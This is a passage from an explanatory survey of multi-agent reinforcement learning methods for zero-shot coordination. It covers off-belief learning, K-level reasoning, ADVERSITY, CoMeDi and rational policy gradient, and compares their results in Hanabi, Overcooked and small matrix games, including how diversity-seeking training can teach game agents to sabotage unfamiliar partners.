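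### What the higher levels add

Repeating the training with level 1 as the new π₀ produces level 2, and so on. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner's earlier moves came from a sensible grounded player. If the partner passed up a move that looked good, the agent infers that the partner saw a reason not to make it.

Hu and colleagues trained agents at four levels of off-belief learning, with five seeds per level. They tested the agents in self-play, in cross-play and with three unfamiliar partners: Rank Bot, Color Bot and Clone Bot, which was trained to imitate play in about 241,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena.

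| Level | Self-play | Cross-play | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Most of the improvement came at level 2. Level 4 beat the other-play agents in cross-play, and even level 1 scored higher with Clone Bot than they did. But Clone Bot averaged 21.01 with itself, so a score of 16.76 with it still reflects many misunderstandings. Scores with Rank Bot peaked at level 2, while scores with Color Bot kept rising. In three-player Hanabi, cross-play scores rose from 20.41 at level 1 to 23.02 at level 4, but the best score with Clone Bot was 14.09, again at level 2.

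The split between the two bots suggests that the higher levels move towards colour conventions. Hu and colleagues trace these conventions to level 1. To get its partner to play a card, a grounded player first hints the colour or the rank, whichever is more likely to leave the partner with a card that is safe to play. The order of the hints therefore carries information about the hand. Level 1 does not use this information, but the next belief model learns it, and level 2 turns it into a convention. Every run starts from the same grounded policy, so they tend to develop the same conventions.

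Fukushima and colleagues measured this process using a metric they call the convention gap. For each card played, they calculated the probability of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. The gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. It rose from 1.57 percentage points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5, an additional level included with the released agents. Level 5 chose plays that looked about three times as risky as those of level 1, but they failed less often.

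*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) reports that one rule, that a colour hint marks a playable card, accounts for three quarters of the gap at level 5. When a level-5 player immediately plays a card whose colour the partner has just named, the chance of failure expected from the hint's literal meaning is 41.1 per cent, but only 0.8 per cent of these plays fail. At level 1, such plays failed almost as often as expected from the literal meaning. When the researchers barred level-5 agents from playing any card for which hints had revealed only the colour, the average score fell by 5.77 points.

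### Training all the levels together

Good Hanabi agents can also come from a hierarchy that starts with a random player and trains each level as a best response to the one below, but only with the right training schedule. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained such hierarchies in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Level 1 trains with a partner who ignores every hint, so it averages only about 4 points in self-play, compared with nearly 21 for level 1 of off-belief learning.

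In the standard schedule, each level trains for 24 hours with a fixed, already trained partner. Level-5 agents scored 22.77 with the level-4 agents they had trained with but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. They lost all their lives in 0.4 per cent of games with their training partners and 19.8 per cent with the others, although the second figure varied greatly between runs. The agents had learned habits that worked only with their training partners.

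Cui and colleagues then trained all the levels at the same time, regularly giving each level an updated copy of its partner. The fifth level now scored 23.16 with level-4 agents from other runs and lost all its lives in only 0.6 per cent of those games.

A changing partner prevents overfitting in two ways. Early in training every policy is close to random, so the level above encounters a wider range of situations. The average of many versions of a policy is also less predictable than the final version, which makes it harder to read a private meaning into any action. Cui and colleagues tested the second effect by training networks to predict hidden cards from a level-1 player's actions. The predictions were less accurate when the actions came from many stages of training than when they came only from the final policy.

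Their strongest agent, SyKLRBR, is a best response to a mixture of all the levels, and about three quarters of its training partners come from the top two.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels trained in sequence | 16.97 | 17.17 | 12.36 | 14.80 | 13.03 |
| Levels trained together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.90 | 17.21 | 15.86 |
| SyKLRBR | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.01 | 17.62 | 16.59 |
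| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.00 |

Cui and colleagues report that SyKLRBR achieved the best result so far with Clone Bot, a bot that imitates people, scoring 16.59 compared with 16.00 for off-belief learning. Hu and colleagues, however, list off-belief learning at 16.76, so the ranking depends on which measurement one uses. The scores are too close to give either method a clear lead with this partner.

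### Why handshakes lose their use

In the earlier game, Alice sets the lamp before she sees the pet. Bob, the saboteur, treats a lit lamp as a password and names the wrong animal when the lamp is off.

Off-belief learning gives Bob no reason to behave this way. Suppose the lamp is off, the barrier is gone and he sees a cat. A random Alice could easily have produced this history, so he needs a good response to it. Saying "cat" earns 10 and saying "dog" loses 10, whatever the lamp shows. The same applies to every history in the game, because a random π₀ takes every action with some probability. This resembles requiring an agent to respond well to a partner who occasionally tries every action, the stronger condition that would close the gaps in the best-response constraint.

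Bob also cannot learn from the lamp who his partner is. He believes that any partner's past actions came from π₀ and future actions will come from π₁. No early move can change either belief, so testing a partner's identity would be useless. Alice would gain nothing by sending a password, because nobody would respond to it. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) make the same point about ordinary signals in *Off-Team Learning*, where they note that an agent gains nothing by signalling private information if its partner will interpret the signal as one of π₀'s moves.

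Higher-level agents do draw conclusions from a partner's actions, but only about the hidden cards. A level-2 agent interprets every partner's actions as those of a level-1 player, whether or not the partner came from its own training run.

This design prevents handshakes, but the method does not explicitly ban sabotage. It maximises the shared reward and has no term for the score with strangers. If a designer adds a reward for doing badly with another team, agents again have an incentive to lower the score, and, as in the earlier matrix game, they can act on it without recognising anyone. ADVERSITY, covered in the next section, builds on off-belief learning to handle this case. The argument also assumes accurate values for every history. A trained network may respond badly to a move it has rarely seen. This would be an error rather than a learned attack, but the partner would lose the same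 points.

### Turn order and access to a simulator

The uniqueness theorem requires players to move one at a time. If two players choose simultaneously in a single round, there are no earlier actions to reinterpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. In a game that gives a reward of 1 when both players choose the same of two actions, separate training runs can settle on different actions.

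Hu and colleagues treat simultaneous moves as successive ones, with the second player unable to see the first player's move. The second player assumes that the first chose according to π₀, which restores a unique solution. The order of the players can affect the solution, so the designers would have to agree on an order.

Off-belief learning's unique solution can also be poor. In the ten-lever game, the second player believes that the first pulled a lever at random, so the method fails in the same way as high-entropy training. As T approaches zero, both players choose evenly among the nine equal levers and miss the 0.9 lever that other-play finds. Higher levels do not help, because each starts from the same behaviour.

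The learned version also needs a simulator that can run the game forward from any imagined state. This is easy for a card game already implemented in software, where the unknown part of the state is five cards. It would be much harder for traffic, where the unknowns include what other drivers can see and intend. K-level training needs only ordinary play, which Cui and colleagues present as its main practical advantage.

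### Errors that grow from level to level

In theory every run learns the same policy at each level, but in practice the runs diverge. Hu and colleagues saw this even in the cat-and-dog game and attributed it to situations that occur too rarely for accurate learning. A small calculation shows how serious the effect can be. At a temperature of 1, a level-1 Alice uses the lamp in fewer than 2 per cent of games. If the belief model for level 2 learns from 100 games in which she turned it on, there is about a 62 per cent chance that one animal makes up more than 52.5 per cent of the sample, even though cats and dogs are equally likely. That is enough for Bob to start guessing that animal. An Alice who sees it can then earn 10 with the lamp instead of 5 with the barrier, which restores the arbitrary code.

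Hu and colleagues suggest a higher temperature or stronger regularisation. A higher temperature makes rare actions more common, so the belief model has more examples to learn from, but it also makes the policy more random and lowers its score.

A related problem is that the belief model learns from one policy's games and then has to interpret another's. The mismatch is greatest at level 1. Random players score almost nothing and soon lose their lives, while π₁ learns to score about 20 and so reaches positions the model has hardly seen. Cui and colleagues addressed this in their work on off-team learning. Training the model directly on π₁'s games would teach it π₁'s conventions, so they used those games only as starting points:

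1. They take a player's history from a game played by π₁.
2. The belief model proposes a hidden state that fits this history.
3. The older policy, π₀, takes the next action in the imagined state.
4. The belief model learns from the resulting history and state.

In this way the model learns what π₀'s actions would reveal in positions that π₀ itself seldom reaches.

To make the problem easier to see, Cui and colleagues reduced the number of lives to two and removed a check that rejects impossible hands. The ordinary belief model then produced a possible hand at about 83 per cent of steps, and the new one at more than 99.5 per cent. The new model raised the level 1 cross-play score from 16.71 to 21.15. Hanabi's rules had masked much of the damage, since the gain with the check in place was much smaller, from 20.17 to 21.05.

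The agent can also train with any partner policy, because the learning target still treats the partner's past actions as π₀'s. In normal three-life Hanabi, ordinary off-belief learning peaked at a cross-play score of 24.10 at level 3 and slipped to 23.99 by level 5. When both the agent and the belief model trained on a wider range of play, the score kept rising, to 24.30.

Cui and colleagues also tried adding 3,200 recorded games by a particular partner. The score rose from 14.47 to 15.66 with Rank Bot and from 16.19 to 16.64 with Clone Bot. Both gains are small relative to the variation between runs. However, the agents caused about a quarter fewer losses from running out of lives with Rank Bot, and 29 per cent fewer with Clone Bot. The researchers describe their procedures as heuristics that do not converge to an exact solution.

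Much simpler training has since reached similar scores in Hanabi. In two-player cross-play, Forkel and colleagues' own implementation of off-belief learning scored 24.30 at level 6, while their high-entropy IPPO agents scored 24.45. Training one seed took more than 240 GPU hours for off-belief learning and more than 40 for IPPO. With three players, off-belief learning scored 24.47 at level 4, and two IPPO networks scored 24.28 and 24.55.

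Off-belief learning still has an advantage when good play depends on a reliable partner. In the version of the cat-and-dog game where removing the barrier lowers the reward by 8, Alice learns to bail under high-entropy training. With off-belief learning at a low temperature, she can expect Bob to answer correctly, so she removes the barrier.

### Safe play when a convention was possible

Off-belief learning can also be too cautious. Suppose the same Alice and Bob play the cat-and-dog game repeatedly and see the result after each round. Alice could pick a lamp code and keep to it. Bob would have to guess in the first round, for an average reward of 0, but he would learn her code from the result, and they could earn 10 in every later round. Over three rounds this gives 20, compared with 15 for removing the barrier each time, and the advantage grows by 5 with each further round.

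Agents trained with off-belief learning would remove the barrier every time. Bob treats Alice's earlier uses of the lamp as random, so even after a hundred consistent signals he would have learned nothing about the next one. With exact computation, higher levels would not change this, because no lower level uses the lamp consistently. This is under-coordination, because the partners keep to a safe fallback when they could have formed a better convention during play.

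Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often adapt to each other and introduce conventions within a single episode, and conclude that reproducing this will take fundamentally new methods. Chirra and colleagues note that some OvercookedV2 kitchens require partners to establish conventions as they play, which existing methods for zero-shot coordination do not support. Cui and colleagues offer a partial solution with SyKLRBR, which trains an agent with partners from several levels of a hierarchy. The agent may learn to adjust to the partner it meets, but only to the kinds of partner in that hierarchy.

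Even partners that adapt to each other need something to base a convention on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that when several objects in an episode are interchangeable, removing arbitrary conventions does not determine what the agents should coordinate around. It proposes that they use shared attention, so that an object both are attending to can serve as the reference point.

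Experienced human Hanabi players sometimes hint one card to tell their partner to play a different one, a convention that no level of off-belief learning acquired. Fukushima and Puphal examined games from an online community that teaches this technique, looking at plays of an unhinted card immediately after a colour hint about another card. If the hints are read literally, 69.6 per cent of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7 per cent did. Level-5 agents almost never make such plays. The researchers suggest that the method itself may be responsible, because each level can infer from a hint only what the level below uses it to convey, and a grounded player uses a colour hint to tell its partner about the hinted card.

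## Training that hides whether the partner is a stranger

Off-belief learning gives agents no reason to sabotage a stranger, but its runs tend to find the same conventions, so it cannot supply varied training partners by itself. A designer who wants variety still has to reward agents for scoring low with existing teams, and this reward taught agents to use handshakes and ruin games. Two methods published in 2023, ADVERSITY and CoMeDi, keep the reward but try to prevent an agent from working out when it applies.

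Suppose a bad move costs the team c points if the agent is playing with its own partner and d points if it is playing with a stranger. Let q be the probability, given everything in the agent's history, that the partner is the stranger and training has reversed the sign of the reward. The bad move then raises the agent's expected training reward if

qd > (1 − q)c

If the move does equal harm in both cases, sabotage increases the expected reward only when q is above one half. The worst-response agents in the Hanabi experiment played a quarter of their games with the repulser, so q started at 0.25. A handshake in the first few turns could raise it almost to 1. Without the handshake, q would have stayed at 0.25, and a plainly bad move would have lowered their training reward.

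### ADVERSITY

Cui and colleagues built ADVERSITY, short for adversarial diversity, on top of off-belief learning. It takes a fixed repulser μ and trains a new agent whose conventions clash with those of μ. Training at one level works as follows:

1. The current policy plays a real game with itself, and the player whose turn it is chooses an action.
2. The program decides at random what kind of fictitious transition to use. With probability λ it is a repulsive one, and otherwise it is an ordinary off-belief one.
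3. For a repulsive transition, the program draws an imagined hand from a belief model of the repulser, as if μ had made every earlier move. It applies the chosen action, lets μ reply, and reverses the sign of both rewards.
4. For an ordinary transition, it draws the hand from the belief model of the level below, lets the current policy reply, and leaves the rewards as they are.
5. It calculates the learning target and returns to the real game, where the chosen action takes effect.

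The target is

w(r′ₜ + γr′ₜ₊₁) + γ²V_diff(τ′ₜ₊₂)

where w is −1 for a repulsive transition and +1 for an ordinary one. V_diff is the expected return from the player's next turn onwards, assuming that the program makes a new random choice at every later turn. Averaging over the two kinds of transition gives the value of an action:

Q_diff(a | τᵢ) = (1 − λ) E[r′ₜ + γr′ₜ₊₁ + γ²V_diff(τ′ₜ₊₂)] + λ E_μ[−r′ₜ − γr′ₜ₊₁ + γ²V_diff(τ′ₜ₊₂)]

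The first average uses the beliefs of the level below and the current policy's replies. The second uses the repulser's beliefs and replies.

The random choice in step 2 ignores the history, so q equals λ at every turn. The chance of a repulsive transition stays the same even after a series of moves that μ would never make. The real game is always self-play, so changing the partner in the imagined step does not affect which positions the agent learns from.

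A simplified Hanabi example shows which plays this rewards. It counts a successful play as 1 and a failed one as −1, ignores later turns, and sets λ to 0.25.

| Card played | Result under the agent's own convention | Result under the repulser's convention | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playable under either convention | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Playable only under the agent's own | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Playable only under the repulser's | −1 | 1 | −1 |
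| Known to be unplayable | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The best play works only under the agent's own convention. Playing a card that the hints have already shown to be useless fails under both conventions, so it loses more in ordinary transitions than it gains in repulsive ones. For a worst-response agent that has recognised the repulser, only the second column of results matters, with its sign reversed, so playing the useless card is worth 1.

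If μ had to continue from a hand that was unlikely given its own earlier moves, it might play badly because the situation was unfamiliar. Redrawing the hand with the repulser's belief model also makes this less likely, so a low score is more likely to come from a conflict between the two conventions.

### Seven levels with a falling λ

Ordinary transitions pose a different problem, because an agent that learned from its own current beliefs could develop arbitrary codes, as in self-play. To prevent this, Cui and colleagues trained a hierarchy of seven levels, starting from the grounded belief. They set λ to 0.25 at level 1 and reduced it by 0.08 per level to a minimum of zero, which it reached at level 5.

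The higher levels make up for the limited skill of a grounded player, as they do in off-belief learning. The last three levels contain no repulsive transitions. They can still be incompatible with μ, because each level interprets earlier moves through the beliefs of the level below and so inherits its conventions. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that the method finds conventions that are stable without a continuing reward for incompatibility.

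They trained three agents against each of the four repulsers from the sabotage experiment. All results are for the highest level.

| Repulser | Self-play | Score with repulser | Inter-seed cross-play | Sabotages per game with repulser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 24.22 | 1.94 | 24.09 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 24.03 | 2.98 | 10.93 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 23.94 | 7.48 | 21.38 | 0.05 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.11 | 9.07 | 8.33 | 0.09 |

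These counts are far below those of the worst-response agents and close to the 0.057 that off-belief agents commit in self-play. The counts exclude sabotage through blind plays, but the ADVERSITY agents accounted for an even share of the lost lives, which makes such sabotage unlikely.

It is less clear which part of the method reduced the sabotage. An agent that trains with λ = 0 has no incentive to do badly with anyone, so the last three levels might have removed sabotage left over from the earlier ones. Sabotage counts for levels 1 to 3 would show how much sabotage hiding the partner prevents by itself, but Cui and colleagues do not report them.

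### Uneven results between runs

The inter-seed scores vary far more than the sabotage counts. The three adversaries of Rank Bot averaged 24.09 with each other, almost as much as in self-play. All three learned to use colour hints to point out playable cards, apparently because colour was the obvious alternative once rank hints were ruled out. They scored about 20 with Color Bot and with the off-belief agent.

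Other repulsers left their adversaries no such obvious choice. Among the adversaries of Color Bot, two runs averaged 21.15 together, while the third averaged 8.67 with one of them and 2.97 with the other. The adversaries of the off-belief agent averaged 2.17, 8.86 and 13.96 in their three pairings. One of them had learned to discard its last card as a signal to play, whereas the off-belief agent tends to answer a discard with another discard. Off-belief learning finds the conventions that follow most naturally from the rules, so an agent pushed away from them may have to adopt an arbitrary one.

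The average of 9.07 with the off-belief repulser also obscures a failure in one of the three runs. They scored 1.67, 20.00 and 5.53, so the second remained largely compatible with the agent it was supposed to differ from.

Cui and colleagues argue that their agents are reasonable partners because the agents' scores fall gradually as partners become less similar, whereas the worst-response agents score close to zero with nearly everybody. This holds for most of their agents, but the run that scored 1.67 with the off-belief agent also scored only 1.10 with Rank Bot, 0.44 with Color Bot and 2.23 with Clone Bot. That run would be hard to distinguish from a saboteur by these scores alone.

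### Mixed-play

ADVERSITY depends on hidden cards that the program can redraw, but in the original Overcooked both chefs see the whole kitchen. If one chef leaves a plate in an odd place as a handshake and the partner ignores it, the first chef's observations fit no other state of the kitchen. Sarkar and colleagues argue that reinterpreting the past cannot help in such games, because a stranger can lead the team into situations that never arise in self-play.

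Their solution, mixed-play, turns these situations into part of the team's normal practice. Suppose a designer is training a new policy π, and π* is the most compatible policy found so far. A mixed-play episode has two phases:

1. The program picks a random timestep for the switch. Until then, it chooses at random between π and π* for each player at every step, and it stores none of these steps for training.
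2. At the switch, π takes over both seats without notice and plays to the end for the normal reward. The program stores these steps and treats the situation at the switch as if it were the start of a game.

An agent that meets a partner who has failed the handshake can no longer be sure that sabotage will pay, because π may be about to take over the partner's seat. The full method is called CoMeDi, for "Cross-play optimized, Mixed-play enforced Diversity". It minimises the loss

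L(π) = −J(π, π) + αJ(π, π*) − βJ_M(π, π*)

where J_M is the return from the second phase of mixed-play. The weight α sets the penalty for scoring well with π*, and β sets the importance of playing well after the switch. With β = 0, the loss reduces to plain cross-play minimisation.

The lamp password shows how large β has to be. In mixed-play, the older team μ controls the lamp half the time and leaves it off. Suppose the switch always comes after the lamp is set and before Bob speaks. Bob's wrong answer to an unlit lamp then loses 20 points in half of the mixed-play games, which lowers the training objective by 10β. The same answer also lowers the cross-play return by 10, averaged over the two seatings, which raises the objective by 10α. Honest play is therefore better whenever β is greater than α.

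The designer trains the policies one after another, beginning with ordinary self-play, and keeps earlier ones fixed. Sarkar and colleagues found this more stable than training the whole population together. They suggest first setting β to zero and finding the smallest α beyond which self-play and cross-play scores stop changing much. They then choose β so that the mixed-play score is slightly less than half the self-play score. On average, about half the game remains after the switch, so a score near half means the team continues smoothly from where the first phase ends. An α of 0.5 and a β of 1 usually gave reasonable policies.

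### Balance Beam

Sarkar and colleagues tested mixed-play in Balance Beam, the game on a line of five positions where plain cross-play minimisation had led players to step off the edge. The players start at random positions. After each of their two moves, the team loses a fifth of the distance between them, or gains 1 point if they are in the same position. If a player moves off the line, the team loses 1 point for each remaining step, so the total score lies between −2 and 2.

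Adjacent players cannot both stay where they are, so they need a convention for which way to go. The researchers wrote two test partners by hand, one that breaks ties to the left and one that breaks them to the right. Their first self-play policy scored 1.368 with the right-biased partner but only 0.384 with the left-biased one, so a useful second policy would do well with the left-biased partner. The table gives the second policy's results for four values of β, with α fixed at 0.3.

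| β | Self-play | Cross-play with first policy | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score | Score with left-biased partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1.0 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% | 1.232 |

At β = 0.25 the second policy no longer stepped off the line, but it still gave up points in self-play to keep its cross-play score low. At 0.5 it played perfectly with itself and did best with the left-biased partner. At 1.0 the penalty for compatibility was too weak, and in 24 per cent of games the second policy made exactly the same moves as the first.

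The lamp calculation would put the threshold at β = α = 0.3, but 0.25 was enough here to stop the most obvious sabotage. One likely reason is that games start from random positions, so ordinary self-play already covers many of the situations a stranger could create.

These figures appear to come from only 25 tests. There are 25 possible pairs of starting positions, and every score and percentage in the table is consistent with testing a single policy once from each pair. The 16 per cent would then be four pairs and the 24 per cent six. The experiment shows clearly how β works, but 0.5 may not be the best value in other games, or even in another run of this one.

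### Playing Overcooked with people

For a test with people, Sarkar and colleagues first had to turn each population of policies into a single agent. They trained this agent in self-play and also to imitate the actions that eight different policies took in their own self-play games. One agent learned from a CoMeDi population with α = 0.5 and β = 1, and another from a population trained the same way but with β = 0. A third used ADAP, which rewards policies for differing in their action probabilities, and the fourth was an ordinary self-play agent.

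They recruited 25 paid participants online. After two rounds alone in each of two kitchens, each person played two 40-second rounds with every agent in those kitchens, in random order.

| Agent | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Cross-play minimisation alone (β = 0) | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| ADAP | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |

In Coordination Ring, people scored higher with CoMeDi than with each of the other three agents (p < 0.001 for each). Eight other people played in person with an expert human and averaged 3.25, also lower than the average with CoMeDi (p = 0.045). This second comparison is weaker because the group was small and played under different conditions.

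The CoMeDi agent's advantage over the β = 0 agent is the best evidence that mixed-play helps with real partners, since the two differ only in β. But the advantage may not come from removing sabotage. When each agent played with a copy of itself in Coordination Ring, the CoMeDi agent served 5.36 dishes and the β = 0 agent only 3.06, so the CoMeDi agent was better at the game even with a familiar partner. Mixed-play makes policies practise from a wider range of situations, which could improve their general skill even in a game where nobody sabotages. With two simulated partners in five kitchens, the CoMeDi agent again beat the β = 0 agent in eight of ten comparisons.

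To check whether people follow different conventions, the researchers also trained a classifier to match game situations to the eight CoMeDi policies. In Coordination Ring, 20 people were closest to the plain self-play policy, three to the eighth policy and two to the third. In Cramped Room, 16 were closest to the fifth policy, eight to the second and one to the sixth. Nobody kept to a single convention throughout. One participant complained that the CoMeDi agent sometimes broke an established flow, which Sarkar and colleagues attribute to the agent's lack of memory.

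### Self-play from every state

Mixed-play discards everything before the switch, so the agent learns to recover from just one situation per episode. In 2025, Loo and colleagues proposed a more efficient version called XPM-Sim (XPM stands for cross-play minimisation). It stores the states that the team visits both with itself and with earlier agents, then simulates self-play from any of them with the normal reward. Any state reached with a stranger can therefore become the start of a game that rewards cooperation, so separate mixed-play episodes are unnecessary.

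They compared it with LIPO and CoMeDi in the four-checkpoint game, with eight agents per method and early endings as the measure of sabotage.

| Method | Early endings in cross-play | Self-play reward |
|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 59% | 2.12 |
| CoMeDi | 9% | 30.67 |
| XPM-Sim | 1.1% | 21.50 |

Among CoMeDi's agents, only the last two ended games early, the seventh in 17.5 per cent of its games and the eighth in 57 per cent. With only four checkpoints, ways of being incompatible without sabotage may have run out by then, leaving sabotage as the easiest way to lower the cross-play score further. XPM-Sim's seventh agent ended 9 per cent of its games early, and the other XPM-Sim agents ended none early.

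The comparison may be unfair to CoMeDi, because some of the difference between 9 and 1.1 per cent may come from the settings. Loo and colleagues gave CoMeDi a cross-play weight of 0.5 and a mixed-play weight of 0.25, whereas Sarkar and colleagues recommend a mixed-play weight twice the cross-play weight. In the lamp game, a mixed-play weight of 0.25 would not be enough to prevent sabotage.

XPM-Sim requires the exact rules for how the game moves from one state to the next. When these are unavailable, a second version called XPM-WM learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state and reward. Loo and colleagues tested XPM-WM in Overcooked, but they measured the sabotage rates above only with the exact rules.

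With the learned model, training a large population takes fewer games. If b is the number of games in a training batch and m the number of agents in the population, LIPO requires bm games per update and CoMeDi b(m + 1), while XPM-WM requires only b. But depending on the kitchen, training the model together with the first agent took 20 to 80 million steps, and each later agent took 2 to 6 million.

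In the five original kitchens, XPM-WM agents served an average of 12.36 dishes with themselves and 0.42 with each other. CoMeDi agents averaged 9.35 and 2.80. Loo and colleagues interpret XPM-WM's wider gap as a sign that its agents are skilled and have truly incompatible conventions, but the result in Cramped Room makes this doubtful. XPM-WM agents served 10.23 dishes with themselves and 0.43 with each other there, although Lauffer and colleagues had trained teams in that kitchen that scored as well with each other as with themselves. Since good teams have little to disagree about in Cramped Room, such a large gap could mean that the agents sabotage their partners or fail in unfamiliar situations.

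Loo and colleagues also tested final agents with 40 people, who each played 20 games. Agents trained with LIPO, CoMeDi and XPM-WM populations achieved similar scores, but mixed-play had made a large difference in Sarkar and colleagues' earlier study. The way the final agents learned might explain the different results. Sarkar and colleagues' agent copied actions from self-play games, which could include handshakes. Loo and colleagues' agent had a memory and learned by playing with the population, so it could discover which partners needed a handshake and adjust.

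### Requirements of each method

| | ADVERSITY | CoMeDi | XPM-Sim | XPM-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Order of moves | One at a time, visible to all | Any | Any | Any |
| Simulator | Must run from imagined states | Ordinary play is enough | Must run from any visited state | Learned from play |
| Main expense | Seven policies and their belief models for each new agent | Extra games with every earlier agent | Many simulated games | Training the world model |

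Cui and colleagues say their method's main limitation is the amount of computing it needs. They ran 6,400 games in parallel to train a single policy, and could not train all seven levels at once with the hardware they had. Sarkar and colleagues needed about three hours on one graphics card for each Overcooked configuration. XPM-WM also requires some knowledge of the task, because the designer has to list events for the model to predict, such as picking up an ingredient or delivering a soup. When the model predicted only the total reward, the agents learned nothing useful.

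The choice also depends on what partners have to coordinate. Sarkar and colleagues recommend ADVERSITY for games like Hanabi, where conventions convey hidden information, and acknowledge that CoMeDi would not perform as well there. They consider CoMeDi better suited to tasks where partners divide up work or commit to a shared plan.

Removing saboteurs does not by itself make a population realistic. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, point out that each partner from LIPO or CoMeDi keeps to one convention, so a learner trained with them always follows its partner's convention, even when the partner could have switched to a better one. They add partners that can follow several conventions but not all, which teaches the learner to find out which ones its partner can follow. *PopGen* (2026) instead generates varied partners by turning written descriptions of behaviour into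 programs. In all four environments, learners trained with these programs coordinated better with new partners than learners from earlier population methods did, though every test partner was artificial.

### When hiding the partner is not enough

Mixed-play works only if repeating a handshake reduces reward. Suppose the agents have a lamp that they can set at every step without losing reward. As soon as π takes over both seats, its players can light the lamp again. In rewarded play, Bob then sees an unlit lamp for at most one step after the switch, so he can safely treat a lamp that stays off as the sign of a stranger. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest removing penalty-free signals that the task doesn't need or giving signals different penalties.

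An agent can also benefit from sabotage when it has no idea who its partner is, as in the earlier matrix game. The condition qd > (1 − q)c can hold for any q above zero if a move harms strangers much more than it harms the agent's own team. Switching from action C to action D lowers player Y's payoff by 0.1 with its own partner and by 1 with the other team's player, so Y benefits from D whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Lauffer and colleagues use this game to argue that no amount of confusion about the partner can rule out sabotage.

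Sarkar and colleagues advise designers that games in which players cannot see each other's actions need no mixed-play, because handshakes are impossible there. The example contradicts this advice, since players still have an incentive to choose D. Mixed-play would not remove that incentive, because a one-step game has no earlier moves to vary. At best, it would add more self-play. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, D would then still score higher than C, at 2.05 to 2.

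Lauffer and colleagues expect ADVERSITY to fail in this game too, but they treat λ, the weight on low scores, as fixed. ADVERSITY sets λ to zero in its last three levels, where an agent gains nothing from a stranger's losses and so has no reason to prefer D. CoMeDi keeps its penalty until the end of training, and Lauffer and colleagues later found that its agents still sabotaged games in Overcooked.

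## Making training partners difficult without making them hostile

ADVERSITY and CoMeDi reward an agent for scoring low with an unfamiliar partner, then make that partner hard to recognise. Later methods change what they reward a difficult partner for, or never reward low scores. Most of them also look for partners that expose a learner's weaknesses, so that the learner can correct them.

In chess, self-play supplies difficult training partners automatically. An opponent that finds a weakness wins more games, and the learner keeps losing until it fixes the problem. In a cooperative game, a partner that exploits a weakness also lowers its own reward, so both agents learn to avoid situations that expose the weakness without fixing it.

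A designer can try to make a training partner difficult by training it as an adversary that minimises the learner's reward. The adversary's easiest strategy is to stop cooperating. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, a chef who never moves holds the score at zero whatever the learner does. Reinforcement learning compares the results of different actions, so the learner can't learn anything when every action earns the same reward.

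Lauffer and colleagues proposed the best-response constraint to rule out such refusals. It changes nothing in a two-player zero-sum game, because the policy that hurts the learner most is already the best response to the learner. In a cooperative game, it excludes policies that would be a poor reply to every possible partner.

### Rational policy gradient

Checking this constraint directly would mean searching through all possible partners. Rational policy gradient (RPG) instead trains a suitable partner, called a manipulator, alongside each agent that the designer wants to constrain, called a base agent. The base agent learns only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator pursues the adversarial goal, but can advance it only by shaping what the base agent learns. After training, the designer discards the manipulators and keeps the base agents.

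In the earlier matrix game, the adversary's action D earns 1 with B and 0 with A, and E always earns −1. If the learner always plays A, the manipulator takes the learner's seat in a separate copy of the game and plays B. The adversary then learns to play D, which earns 0 with the real learner. Teaching the adversary to play E would do more damage, but the manipulator can't do this because E is never a best response to A, B or a mixture of the two.

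Let θᵢ be the parameters of base agent i, θᵢᴹ those of its manipulator, U the base agent's reward and Oᵢ the adversarial objective. The base agent's update is

θᵢ′ = θᵢ + α ∇_θᵢ U(θᵢ, θᵢᴹ)

and the manipulator's is

θᵢᴹ ← θᵢᴹ + η ∇_θᵢᴹ Oᵢ(θ₁′, …, θₘ′)

where α and η set the step sizes and m is the number of base agents. The manipulator does not play in the games that determine Oᵢ. It affects them only because θᵢ′ depends on θᵢᴹ, so the program has to differentiate through the base agent's learning step. This technique is known as opponent shaping.

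One round of training works as follows:

1. The program copies every base agent.
2. Each copy plays with its manipulator and takes a gradient step towards a higher reward. It repeats this N times, a process called lookahead.
3. The updated copies play each other, and the program measures the adversarial objective.
4. Each manipulator takes a gradient step on that objective, differentiating through all N steps of its base agent's learning.
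5. The real base agents take one ordinary step with their manipulators, and the program deletes the copies.

A longer lookahead lets a manipulator anticipate how the other agents will react. In the matrix game, the learner is safest playing A and B equally often. With a short lookahead, the two sides' strategies tend to cycle around this balance, but Lauffer and colleagues found that the learner settled on it when the lookahead had enough steps.

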